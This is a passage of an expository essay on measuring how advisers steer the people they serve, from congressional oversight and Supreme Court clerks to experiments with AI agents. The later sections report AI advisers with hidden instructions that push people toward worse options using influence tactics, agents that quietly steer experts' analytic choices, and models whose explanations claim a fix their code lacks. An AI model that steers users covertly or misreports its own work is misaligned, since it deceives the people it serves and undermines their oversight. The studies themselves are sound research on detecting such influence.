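Political scientists had a similar argument about the United States Congress, which rarely reverses regulatory agencies' decisions and holds infrequent, often superficial hearings about them. Many took this as evidence that agencies did as they liked. Others replied that agencies follow Congress's wishes because they fear budget cuts and hostile legislation, so Congress seldom has to act. This second explanation is another case of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it predicts the same lack of conflict as the first.

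A principal's silence is weaker evidence of agreement when overruling the agent is harder. Suppose members of Congress lose one unit for each step an agency moves away from what they want, and reversing the agency would take time and political favours worth ten units. They will do nothing about an agency that is nine steps away, just as they would do nothing about one that does exactly what they want. If reversal took only one unit, silence would mean that the agency was at most about one step away. A minister who can easily reject a proposal therefore gives better evidence of agreement by approving it than Congress gives by doing nothing, provided that she understood the proposal.

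Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, looked for a point on which the two accounts make different predictions. If an agency is under control, its decisions should change when the people controlling it change. The test for a steering effect instead replaces the agent and keeps the principal. They studied the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. In the late 1970s Congress attacked the commission for overreach, and many observers thought Congress was finally regaining control of an agency that had escaped it.

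Weingast and Moran pointed out that most of the senators who had encouraged the commission's aggressive policies had left the subcommittee that oversaw it, and their successors disliked those policies. On this reading, the commission had been following its old principals, and the conflict began when new ones replaced them. Weingast and Moran reported substantial evidence that congressional preferences systematically influenced the commission's decisions.

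Terry Moe replied in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987). According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, he objected that theories of this kind assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also argued that the studies of the commission neglected other institutions with influence over agencies. This is a serious problem for the test because presidents appoint the commissioners. If the White House and the subcommittee move in the same direction, the agency's decisions will follow both, and it will be hard to tell which one it obeyed. The dispute also concerns a single agency over a few years, with too few changes of principal to separate the two influences.

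### Roll rates

Scholars of legislatures measure a party's control over the agenda by its roll rate, the share of votes on which the party is "rolled," meaning that most of its members vote against a measure that passes anyway. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins showed that the majority party in the House of Representatives is rarely rolled, while the minority party often is. They concluded that the majority's leaders prevent votes on bills that would split their party.

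Keith Krehbiel objected in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that a legislature where parties control nothing can produce the same contrast. As a simplified example, suppose existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the median member of the chamber wants 50, and any member can propose a change. Every policy then moves to 50. A majority party whose typical member wants 55 loses only when the old policy was between 50 and 60, or 10% of the time. A minority party whose typical member wants 20 loses whenever the old policy was below 50, or half the time. The majority is rolled less often only because its members are closer to the centre.

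If the majority's leaders controlled the agenda in this example, they would block the 10% of changes their party opposes. The party's roll rate would fall to zero, and the blocked changes would not appear in the voting record. The evidence for agenda control is therefore the gap between zero and the 10% roll rate expected without it. To estimate that expected rate, a researcher has to know what members want and which policies they might have changed. Votes on the measures that reached the floor are a poor guide to either.

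*On Measuring Legislative Agenda Setting Power* (Monroe and Jenkins, 2016) proposes looking at four outcomes, since a group can support or oppose a measure and the measure can pass or fail. It uses data from 85 American state chambers, the Mexican Chamber of Deputies and the Canadian House of Commons. The roll rate covers only the cases in which a measure passes over the group's opposition, so it misses the losses of a group that can block everything it opposes but can't pass anything it supports.

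An acceptance rate uses only half of these outcomes, because it covers only proposals that the agent supports. Two officials might each get 90 of 100 recommendations approved. If the minister also adopts 40 measures from her party or other departments that the first official advised against, but none that the second advised against, the second official seems to have a veto that the acceptance rate doesn't show. An investigator could count these cases if officials put their objections in writing. The count would still need a baseline, since an official who shares the minister's views will have little to object to.

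### Clients who change financial advisers

Some researchers have observed many advisers with different leanings serving similar principals. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used data on Canadian households that invested through financial advisers. An adviser is supposed to fit the portfolio to the client, so a young client who tolerates risk should hold more shares than a nervous one about to retire. If advisers do this, the clients' traits should explain most of the differences between portfolios, and the adviser's identity should explain little more.

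In one study of financial advice, the adviser's identity explained more of the variation in how much of a client's portfolio was in risky assets than the client's own traits did. Client traits, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, explained about 12% of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%. Advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted what their clients held. The advice cost clients about 2.5% of their assets a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than a fund that adjusts risk automatically with age.

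The comparison is reliable only if clients don't choose advisers whose tastes match their own. If cautious people seek out cautious advisers, an apparent effect of the adviser may come from differences between clients that the questionnaire didn't measure. Foerster and colleagues also compared the same client's portfolio under different advisers, which rules out the influence of client traits that stay constant, and found that the adviser still mattered. This result could still be misleading if clients changed advisers because they had become more cautious. Moves forced by an adviser's retirement or death avoid most of that problem.

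The figure for client traits may also be low because people answer questions about risk carelessly, and noisy answers explain less than accurate ones. But this noise can't easily explain why clients' portfolios resemble the adviser's own.

That resemblance also suggests that many advisers believe in what they recommend. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers traded often and bought expensive funds for themselves as well as for clients. Telling a client about her adviser's commission would not reveal this kind of bias. She would need to know that he gives much the same portfolio to everyone, and few clients who thought they were paying for personal advice would probably agree to that.

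### A cutoff in a proxy adviser's rules

Large investment funds vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that analyse the proposals. The largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Shareholders usually vote the way ISS recommends, but this might only mean that ISS and the shareholders dislike the same companies.

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, used a cutoff in ISS's screening rule to study the effect of its recommendations on "say-on-pay" votes, in which shareholders give a non-binding verdict on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below its industry's median. A company just below the cutoff was therefore more likely to get a negative recommendation than one just above it, even though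 their performance was nearly the same.

The calculation divides the drop in shareholder support just below the cutoff by the increase in the likelihood of a negative recommendation. Suppose companies just below the cutoff are 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation than those just above it, and their average support is 5 points lower. If the recommendations caused the whole drop, each negative recommendation lowered support by 5/0.20, or 25 points. Those inputs are invented, but Malenko and Shen also estimated 25 points from the real votes. Studies without such a cutoff have tended to give smaller figures. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Choi, Fisch and Kahan estimated that ISS moved 6% to 10% of votes after accounting for the company characteristics that investors consider, though they studied elections of directors rather than votes on pay.

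Malenko and Shen's estimate depends on nothing else changing at the cutoff. If shareholders treated below-median returns as a warning sign, some of the lost support would not be due to ISS. The estimate also applies only to companies near the median in two early years of say-on-pay voting, when funds had little experience of judging pay. For a company with an outrageous pay plan, the recommendation may matter much less, because shareholders would object anyway.

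A harder objection is that the 25 points may reflect informed deference rather than steering, since closer review can uncover real problems in pay reports that funds have no time to read. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how the funds would have voted after reading the reports themselves. The savers on whose behalf the funds vote are a second principal, and few of them have heard of ISS.

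Glass Lewis, the second-largest proxy adviser, announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing standard recommendations from 2027 and would advise clients according to their own policies instead. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm would stop using outside proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. It planned to use an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, to gather and analyse information for those votes.

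Replacing an outside adviser with software could bring a fund's votes closer to its own policy, but it also makes influence harder to study from outside. Malenko and Shen needed a published ISS rule and recommendations they could compare with votes. An internal system may have cutoffs that nobody outside the fund sees. Researchers could still compare the votes of funds that switched with those of funds that kept their advisers at the same meetings. A sudden change in the difference between the two groups would suggest that either the old adviser or the new system was influencing votes, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

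### Supreme Court clerks

The US Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year and agrees to hear around one in a hundred. Most justices share a pool of law clerks, recent graduates who usually serve for a year. Each petition goes to one clerk, who summarises it in a memo for all the justices in the pool and recommends whether to take the case.

Raw agreement between clerks and justices is almost meaningless because both reject nearly every petition. If a clerk and a justice each independently picked 1% of petitions at random, they would still agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore concentrate on petitions that at least one justice thought worth discussing.

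*The Role of Law Clerks in the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting Process* (2012), by Ryan Black and Christina Boyd, compares clerks' recommendations with justices' votes, using memos and voting records from Justice Harry Blackmun's papers. In the Court's memo pool, several justices with different views read the same clerk's memo, so their responses to the same advice can be compared. A justice was more likely to follow the recommendation when the clerk worked for a justice with similar views. The justices thus seem to have discounted advice according to its source rather than accepting it automatically. However, the study uses the hiring justice's views as a stand-in for the clerk's, and it can't rule out that like-minded people reached the same conclusion separately. It also leaves out petitions that a discouraging memo kept off the discussion list.

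In *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), Bonica, Chilton and colleagues studied votes on the cases the Court did hear. They used clerks' political donations to measure their politics and asked whether a justice voted differently in years with more liberal or more conservative clerks. A justice whose own views are shifting might hire different clerks, which would produce a correlation even if the clerks had no influence. But justices hire clerks well before the term in which they serve, so Bonica and colleagues could use the timing to separate a justice's views at the time of hiring from her later votes. This works only if justices don't hire in anticipation of where their views are heading. Donations are also a rough measure of clerks' politics, since many young lawyers never donate.

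Bonica and colleagues found that clerks had a modest influence on justices overall but a substantial one in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or closely divided. A busy justice who delegated would probably leave the minor cases to her clerks and decide the major ones herself. They therefore concluded that clerks influence justices by persuading them rather than by deciding for them.

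## Experiments with AI advisers that favour one option

Researchers can instruct an AI adviser to argue for either side of a question, which they can't do with law clerks, so they can measure the steering effect directly.

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which reports an experiment of this kind on experts. They asked 50 analysts who practised causal inference (estimating how much difference something made) to carry out a study with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Each analyst received records of the farms and had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*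 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The analysts had to settle four questions before they could produce an estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describe the choices:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield for each unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms by levels adjustment or by difference-in-differences, two methods explained below
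- whether to assess the service for every farm in the cooperative or only for those that had enrolled
- how to weight the data

Experts could defend either option in each case, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. A fifth flip decided its preferred final recommendation. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side, without distorting the data, and give up its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

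### What 86% agreement means

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so an analyst who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. If the acceptance rate was 86% for both leanings, the formula p + q − 1 gives 0.86 + 0.86 − 1, or a steering effect of 72 percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimated 72 points.

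In about 72 of 100 such decisions, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, she would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin made the agent favour that option in about 14. Those 14 count towards the 86%, although the agent didn't affect them.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each decision. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the coin flips split the analysts about evenly.

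| Decision | Chose the agent's option | Approximate steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62 points |

The agent had the most influence over what to measure, possibly because the best measure depends on what the cooperative wants. A cooperative short of land might care about yield per hectare, while one short of cash might care about yield per unit of cost. An analyst couldn't tell from the farm records which applied, so she had little basis for disputing the agent's argument.

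Some analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them, presumably for reasons of their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 percentage points.

Stating a view first seems to have given analysts some protection, because the effect in these cases was 53 points, compared with 72 overall. Since the overall figure includes these cases, the effect must have been larger than 72 points where analysts had not stated a view. But analysts were not randomly assigned to state a view first. Those who did may have known more about that particular question, and this knowledge, rather than stating a view, may have protected them.

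凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with only 50 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the more experienced analysts and the rest.

### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a much weaker effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured extending the service to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative, a steering effect of 18 percentage points. These figures aren't comparable with the 86%, which measures agreement with the agent. The other 64% in the second group didn't necessarily want to close the service, since TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* mentions another possible recommendation, to prolong the programme.

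The published percentages fit only one roughly even split of 50 analysts, 15 of 28 against 8 of 22. If those are the true numbers, the gap is 17 points (95% confidence interval about −10 to +45), the same as Herdağdelen and colleagues' estimate. The agent may therefore have had no direct effect on the recommendation, or quite a large one, but an effect as large as 72 points is very unlikely.

Tests that take account of all the possible recommendations give similar results. In a simple comparison, a result at least this strong would occur 3.7% of the time if the agent had no effect. In the main statistical model, which also adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, the figure is 6.9%. TecnoAndroid points out that both tests were one-sided, so they looked only for an effect in the agent's favour. Two-sided tests would roughly double both figures, putting both above the conventional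 5% limit.

Experts who followed the agent on four technical questions may have resisted it on the fifth because by then they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. If the estimate was 2% and the board wanted at least 3%, the agent would have had to argue against the analyst's own result. Herdağdelen and colleagues checked how often analysts recommended a policy that their own estimate did not support. The agent's leaning seemed to raise this rate by 23 points, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.110).

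The estimate, however, depended on the four earlier choices. Suppose that enrolled farms now produce 10% more per hectare than the others, but produced 8% more before the service existed. Difference-in-differences compares the changes over time and gives an estimated effect of about 2%. Levels adjustment compares the farms as they are now, after allowing for recorded differences such as size and soil. If those differences explain half of the current gap, the estimate is 5%. Only the second estimate clears the board's threshold. Each method has a known weakness. Difference-in-differences assumes that yields in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the service, and levels adjustment assumes that the records contain every difference that affects yields.

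An agent that persuades an analyst about method can thus affect the recommendation without discussing it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether an analyst would recommend extension or closure from only the agent's leanings on the four technical questions. They were right 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The four leanings can combine in 16 ways, which is a lot for 50 people, so part of that accuracy could be luck. If the result holds in a larger sample, the 17-point effect greatly understates the agent's influence on the recommendation. The agent would then resemble the chair of Levine and Plott's flying club, who got the fleet he wanted by choosing the earlier questions.

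### How the analysts explained their choices

When asked about their decisions after the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices. In justifying them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced these analysts about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role.

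These figures are weaker evidence of self-deception than they look. An analyst who chose difference-in-differences on her own would probably give the same textbook reasons as an agent arguing for it. To interpret the 77%, one would need to know how often analysts use those arguments when no agent has suggested them. Near-identical wording is harder to explain this way. The 15% is ambiguous too, because an analyst who has to justify a method usually explains why it is good and leaves out who suggested it. She may have been convinced by the agent's argument and adopted it, as people do with arguments from books.

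The 52% refers to the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst who compared her estimate with the board's threshold and drew the obvious conclusion had good reason to call the recommendation her own. If she was wrong, it was because she overlooked where the estimate came from.

An older experiment described by The Transmitter provides better evidence that people deny being influenced. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, shifted their valuations towards the listed price as much as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Because the researchers had set the prices,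 they could show that this explanation was incomplete.

A written justification therefore gives an investigator little evidence of who made the decision. A minister's memo that gives three sound reasons for replacing a bridge would look the same whether she worked them out herself or took them from her engineer's paper. Comparing the memo with the paper would show where the reasons came from, but she might have reached the same decision without them.

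### Whether the analysts were captured

The randomised design makes the agent's influence on the four technical choices about as certain as an experiment of this size can. But influence alone isn't capture, and it is harder to show that the analysts departed from the choices they would have made if informed, or that they hadn't agreed to the influence.

The main objection is that both options were reasonable. If an analyst regards two methods as equally good, she loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion and saves time. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not the same as giving up one's intellectual autonomy. Research on reliance on AI usually counts how often people accept wrong answers, and by that measure none of these choices would be a mistake.

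The coin flips still allow a rough estimate of how many decisions differed from the analyst's informed choice. In at least 72 of every 100 decisions, she would have gone along with the agent whichever option it favoured. Suppose that in each of these she would prefer one option after hearing the best case for both. Because coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, she would have chosen the other one half the time, so at least 36 decisions in 100 would differ from her informed choice. If she would instead have been indifferent even after hearing both sides, the number could be zero. The size of the loss therefore depends on how many of the choices were real ties for the person making them. Two options can both be defensible without being tied, since two statisticians can respect each other's methods and still have firm preferences. The 60% who reversed a stated view had a preference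 to begin with, though it may have been weak.

Choices between equally good options can still matter in combination. An analyst who has no preference between two measures or between two methods will still care whether the combination puts the estimate at 2% or 5%. If she follows the agent's advice on each choice separately, she may never notice that its recommendations all favour the same result.

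The same problem arises across a profession. If 100 teams working alone split evenly between two methods, a reader could see from their disagreement that the answer depends on the method. If all of them used agents that favoured the same method, and followed the agents' advice as often as these analysts did, 86 would choose the favoured method and 14 the other, and a reader would see something close to a consensus. Herdağdelen and colleagues raise this concern about policy and, in particular, about AI safety research, where the preferences of AI systems could shape the work meant to check them.

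Consent is also unclear. The analysts chose to work with an agent they knew would give advice, but they didn't know that a coin flip had determined what it would recommend. An analyst who thought the two methods were equally good might not mind. One who had assumed that the advice reflected a weighing of the evidence might well object, like the minister whose medical officer turned out to be consulting for a manufacturer. A rating of whose recommendation it was doesn't show which reaction an analyst would have.

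The experiment is a poor guide to how much agents steer people in ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect, and they expect a weaker influence where the agent has no such instructions. If an ordinary agent argued for one side in only a quarter of such choices, and people followed it as readily when it did, the effect over all the choices would be 18 points instead of 72. An agent can also influence a choice by never mentioning an option, which is separate from how well it argues for one. The experiment also used only one task, for a fictional client.

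The experiment also does not show that AI agents steer people more than human advisers would, because it compared the same agent with two different leanings. An experienced colleague who sat beside each analyst for an hour and argued for difference-in-differences might have swayed them just as much.

Another 11 analysts worked without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. They aren't a reliable baseline, because they chose to work alone and, according to Mediafax, had less experience on average, which may explain their extra errors. The steering effect doesn't depend on them, because it compares people within the group of 50, but it applies only to analysts who were willing to use an agent.

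### When the agent's choice is wrong

Outside an experiment, nobody guarantees that the option an agent favours is reasonable. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether it is when the question is what to measure, the type of question on which Anthropic's analysts deferred most. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

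The difficulty was that past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a hospital may want to predict which patients would do badly without extra care. Some of its sickest patients received extra care and did well, so a model trained on all the records will predict low risk for similar patients. A simple remedy, under certain assumptions, is to train the model only on patients who did not receive the extra care.

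Without a hint in the instructions, none of the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with this problem in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models dealt with it in 23% of their child-welfare responses, 2% of their healthcare responses and 78% of their employment responses. When the instructions spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the models got it right 99% to 100% of the time.

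In 57% of their child-welfare responses without a hint, the newer models acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. A principal who reads only the explanation might assume the agent has fixed it. Zhang and Coston did not test whether analysts accept such code, so their results can't be multiplied by the 92% to give a rate of bad decisions. But the results weaken the argument that deferring on such questions is harmless, because an analyst can't tell whether a question involves a near tie or a mistake until she has examined it, which is much of the work that deferring was meant to save.

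### Advisers with a hidden aim

In another 2026 experiment, some AI advisers promoted an option designed to be worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which was best under the conditions described. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One kind of adviser was neutral, another had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established influence tactics.

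The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option by a factor of about five to eight. For example, multiplying the odds by six would raise the share of people who prefer an inferior option from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 60% (6 to 4). In the experiment, the shift toward inferior options reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

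These effects are not directly comparable with the much larger 72 points among Anthropic's analysts. Sabour and colleagues compared a biased adviser with a neutral one, while Herdağdelen and colleagues compared advisers biased in opposite directions, which covers about twice the distance. Measured from the 50% that chance would produce, their agent moved analysts 36 points towards a reasonable option, close to the 38-point shift towards a worse option in financial decisions. The match is only rough, because 38 was the largest shift and the starting points differed.

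Of these experiments, Sabour and colleagues' comes closest to showing capture. The adviser had its own aim, the researchers knew which option was best, and the participants hadn't agreed to advice meant to mislead them. Most were still satisfied with it. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, so a user satisfaction survey would hardly have revealed the problem. But the situations were imagined, and participants might have checked more carefully before spending their own money.

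### Hiring and writing

The question of whether deferring on a near tie is a mistake has a different answer in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The applicants had matched qualifications, but their names and group memberships suggested different races. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured applicants of one race, participants favoured them too, in up to 90% of cases.

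If the 90% applied to systems with opposite biases, the steering effect would be 80 points, slightly above the analysts' 72. But 90% was the highest figure, reached when the bias was severe. A more important difference is that each choice was defensible on its own, because the applicants were equally qualified, but together the choices amounted to racial discrimination. A manager who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing to correct, so an investigator has to look at the whole series to find the pattern. Most employers would reject that pattern if they saw it, so following the system on ties would still take them away from their informed choice.

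An adviser may also influence people who haven't asked for advice. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short texts on political questions. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured the same side. In a survey afterwards, these people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

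The suggestions had a stronger effect than similar points shown as ordinary text, so their information can't account for the whole change. Completing a sentence with someone else's words may make the opinion feel like one's own. This would fit with the analysts' reuse of the agent's arguments, although no one measured the analysts' initial beliefs in that experiment. Here the outcome was an attitude on a scale rather than a choice between two options, so it shows that a leaning influences people but can't be converted into percentage points of steering.

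### Right and wrong answers

Much of the other research gives people questions with a known answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first of three experiments, compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the assistant's answer with little scrutiny. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it was wrong.

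Shaw and Nave were studying reliance on wrong answers, but their results also show how much the assistant steered people's choices. People chose the right answer 40 percentage points more often when the assistant favoured it than when it favoured a wrong one. This figure includes people who never consulted the assistant, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The 40-point effect is smaller than the analysts' 72 points, perhaps because some participants could solve the puzzles themselves and check the assistant's answer.

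The average result also depends on how often the assistant is right. With these figures, an assistant that was right three-quarters of the time would raise accuracy by 0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 15, or 15 points, while one that was right less than 37.5% of the time would lower it. People who surrender to a good assistant therefore do better on average than people who work alone, and a principal who knows the assistant's record might reasonably accept occasional errors.

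Other designs can't produce a steering effect. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. With these suggestions, participants said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. No group received correct suggestions, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed the AI as readily when it was right. They measure overreliance on wrong answers, including a harm that the analysts' experiment couldn't capture, in which people gave a false answer instead of correctly admitting that they didn't know.

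The studies partly disagree about what helps. In Quattrociocchi and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and immediate feedback improved people's performance, but a faulty assistant still lowered it. Such feedback requires someone who knows the answer, and nobody could have told the cooperative's analysts that they had picked the wrong measure of productivity.

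Skill isn't a dependable safeguard either. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to generalise from, but the result fits the simple explanation that the best readers have the most to lose from a tool that is worse than they are.

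Medical decisions often involve more than accepting or rejecting one suggestion. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians handled one randomly chosen case without AI advice and received one of three kinds of advice on the rest. It also estimates how good their decisions would have been if they had always followed the AI. As in the off-switch game, a clinician's review is useful only if it leads to better decisions than automatic acceptance would.

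The experiment also separates decisions that agree with the AI from decisions adjacent to its advice. A simple acceptance rate would count an adjacent decision as a refusal, even though the AI could have influenced it. The German judges' sentences similarly moved towards a prosecutor's demand that few of them adopted.

### When the principal chooses the adviser

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the adviser or controlled what it favoured. In practice, people often choose which AI system to use and keep the one they like. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies that choice by having participants select among three AI advisers. One agreed with them about both the decision and the reasons for it, one only about the decision, and one only about the reasons. Comparing the first adviser with the third shows how much people value agreement on the decision, and comparing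 the first with the second shows how much they value agreement on the reasons. Participants also chose advisers for tasks in which the AI would do more of the work, up to acting for them, and could decline to use any adviser.

This is relevant to the first explanation for a high acceptance rate, that the principal and agent already agree, but it doesn't measure steering or overreliance. A minister who keeps whichever AI system best matches her views will accept most of its recommendations, even if it never changes her mind.

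A principal's choice of adviser can still leave her open to influence later. If she picked a system because it made the same decisions she did, but its reasons were different, those reasons may lead it to different decisions on new questions. By then she might have stopped checking its recommendations. An adviser that shares her reasons but sometimes disagrees with her conclusions could serve her better, although she would accept its recommendations less often.

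## Studies of which options AI agents put forward

An acceptance rate covers only the options an agent proposes, so it can't show that an engineer left closing the bridge out of his paper. To find such omissions by human advisers, an investigator has to look for earlier drafts or compare similar cases. AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can give the same task to many fresh copies of an agent. The researcher lists everything the copies propose and compares the list with a reference set, such as the methods human experts used on the same problem.

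Suppose experts consider ten approaches to a problem defensible, and 50 runs of an agent propose only four of them. The agent omits 60% of the defensible approaches. A principal who runs the agent once may see even fewer. If each run proposes one approach and 40 of the 50 propose the same one, four in five principals will see only that approach.

An approach that doesn't appear in 50 runs could still have a true frequency of up to about 6%, so more runs might produce it. The 60% figure also gives every approach the same weight, although leaving out the only approach that reverses the conclusion might do much more harm than leaving out six that lead to the same conclusion as the other four.

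The choice of reference set matters too. Experts can overlook good options, and collecting their methods is expensive. Other AI models are a cheaper source, but they may all omit the same options. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, and 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Picking a word is very different from choosing a method, but if models converge like this on harder questions, comparing them with one another will not reveal the options they all omit.

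### Human research teams as the reference set

Social scientists have built good reference sets for data analysis by asking many independent teams to test one hypothesis on one dataset. In one such project, 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task 20 times each to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random.

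| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Typical overlap between two analyses in the group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Included Eastern European countries | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Used a multilevel model of countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Planned an ordered logit, a method for ranked survey answers | 0% | 90% | 40% |

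The overlap is the number of choices that two analyses share, divided by the number that either of them makes. By this measure, Claude Code's analyses varied about as much as the human teams' did, while Codex's were much more alike. No agent's analysis matched any human analysis on all 174 choices that the researchers coded. Both agents used a narrower selection of countries than the human teams did, but they also planned methods that no human plan named. With only 20 runs, some of the differences are uncertain, since 25% of the human teams is five teams and 5% of the Codex runs is one run.

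For *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, following the design of an earlier study with 164 human teams. The agents disagreed because of the same kinds of choices that divide human analysts, but they disagreed over a narrower range and did not try some of the human teams' methods. A single choice could account for most of the disagreement. For example, whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation between estimates of volume.

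Both findings can be true. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every analysis an agent ran, including checks on its main result, whereas Gao and Xiao compared the estimates that agents submitted. An agent that runs 50 variants of four approaches looks more varied than a team that runs 16 variants of seven, but it omits more approaches. The human groups also differed in size, and 164 teams probably use more unusual methods than 20 do, so there are more methods for the agents to miss. The studies covered different subjects and used different versions of Claude, too.

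Variety across many runs is also of little use to a principal who reads one report. Gao and Xiao found that Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models each had stable preferences for particular measures, so someone who always uses the same model will see less variety than the pooled results suggest. The spread of estimates hardly changed when other AI agents reviewed the reports, but it shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated those reports. A firm that gives its agents examples of good past work might narrow their proposals in the same way.

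What the principal asks for also affects which options an agent puts forward. In a second exercise, Gao and Xiao took ten published studies and had an agent list every choice that could reasonably have gone another way. Other agents then judged which alternatives were valid and ran them, producing 1,755 estimates. Some conclusions held up under every valid alternative, but others depended on choices that the published articles did not discuss. In five of the ten articles, the human authors had told readers that a result was robust when their own data did not support this. People leave out options too, and an agent asked for a list can help find them. But AI agents decided which alternatives were valid in this exercise, and a different judge might have produced a different list.

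### One analysis chosen from a hundred

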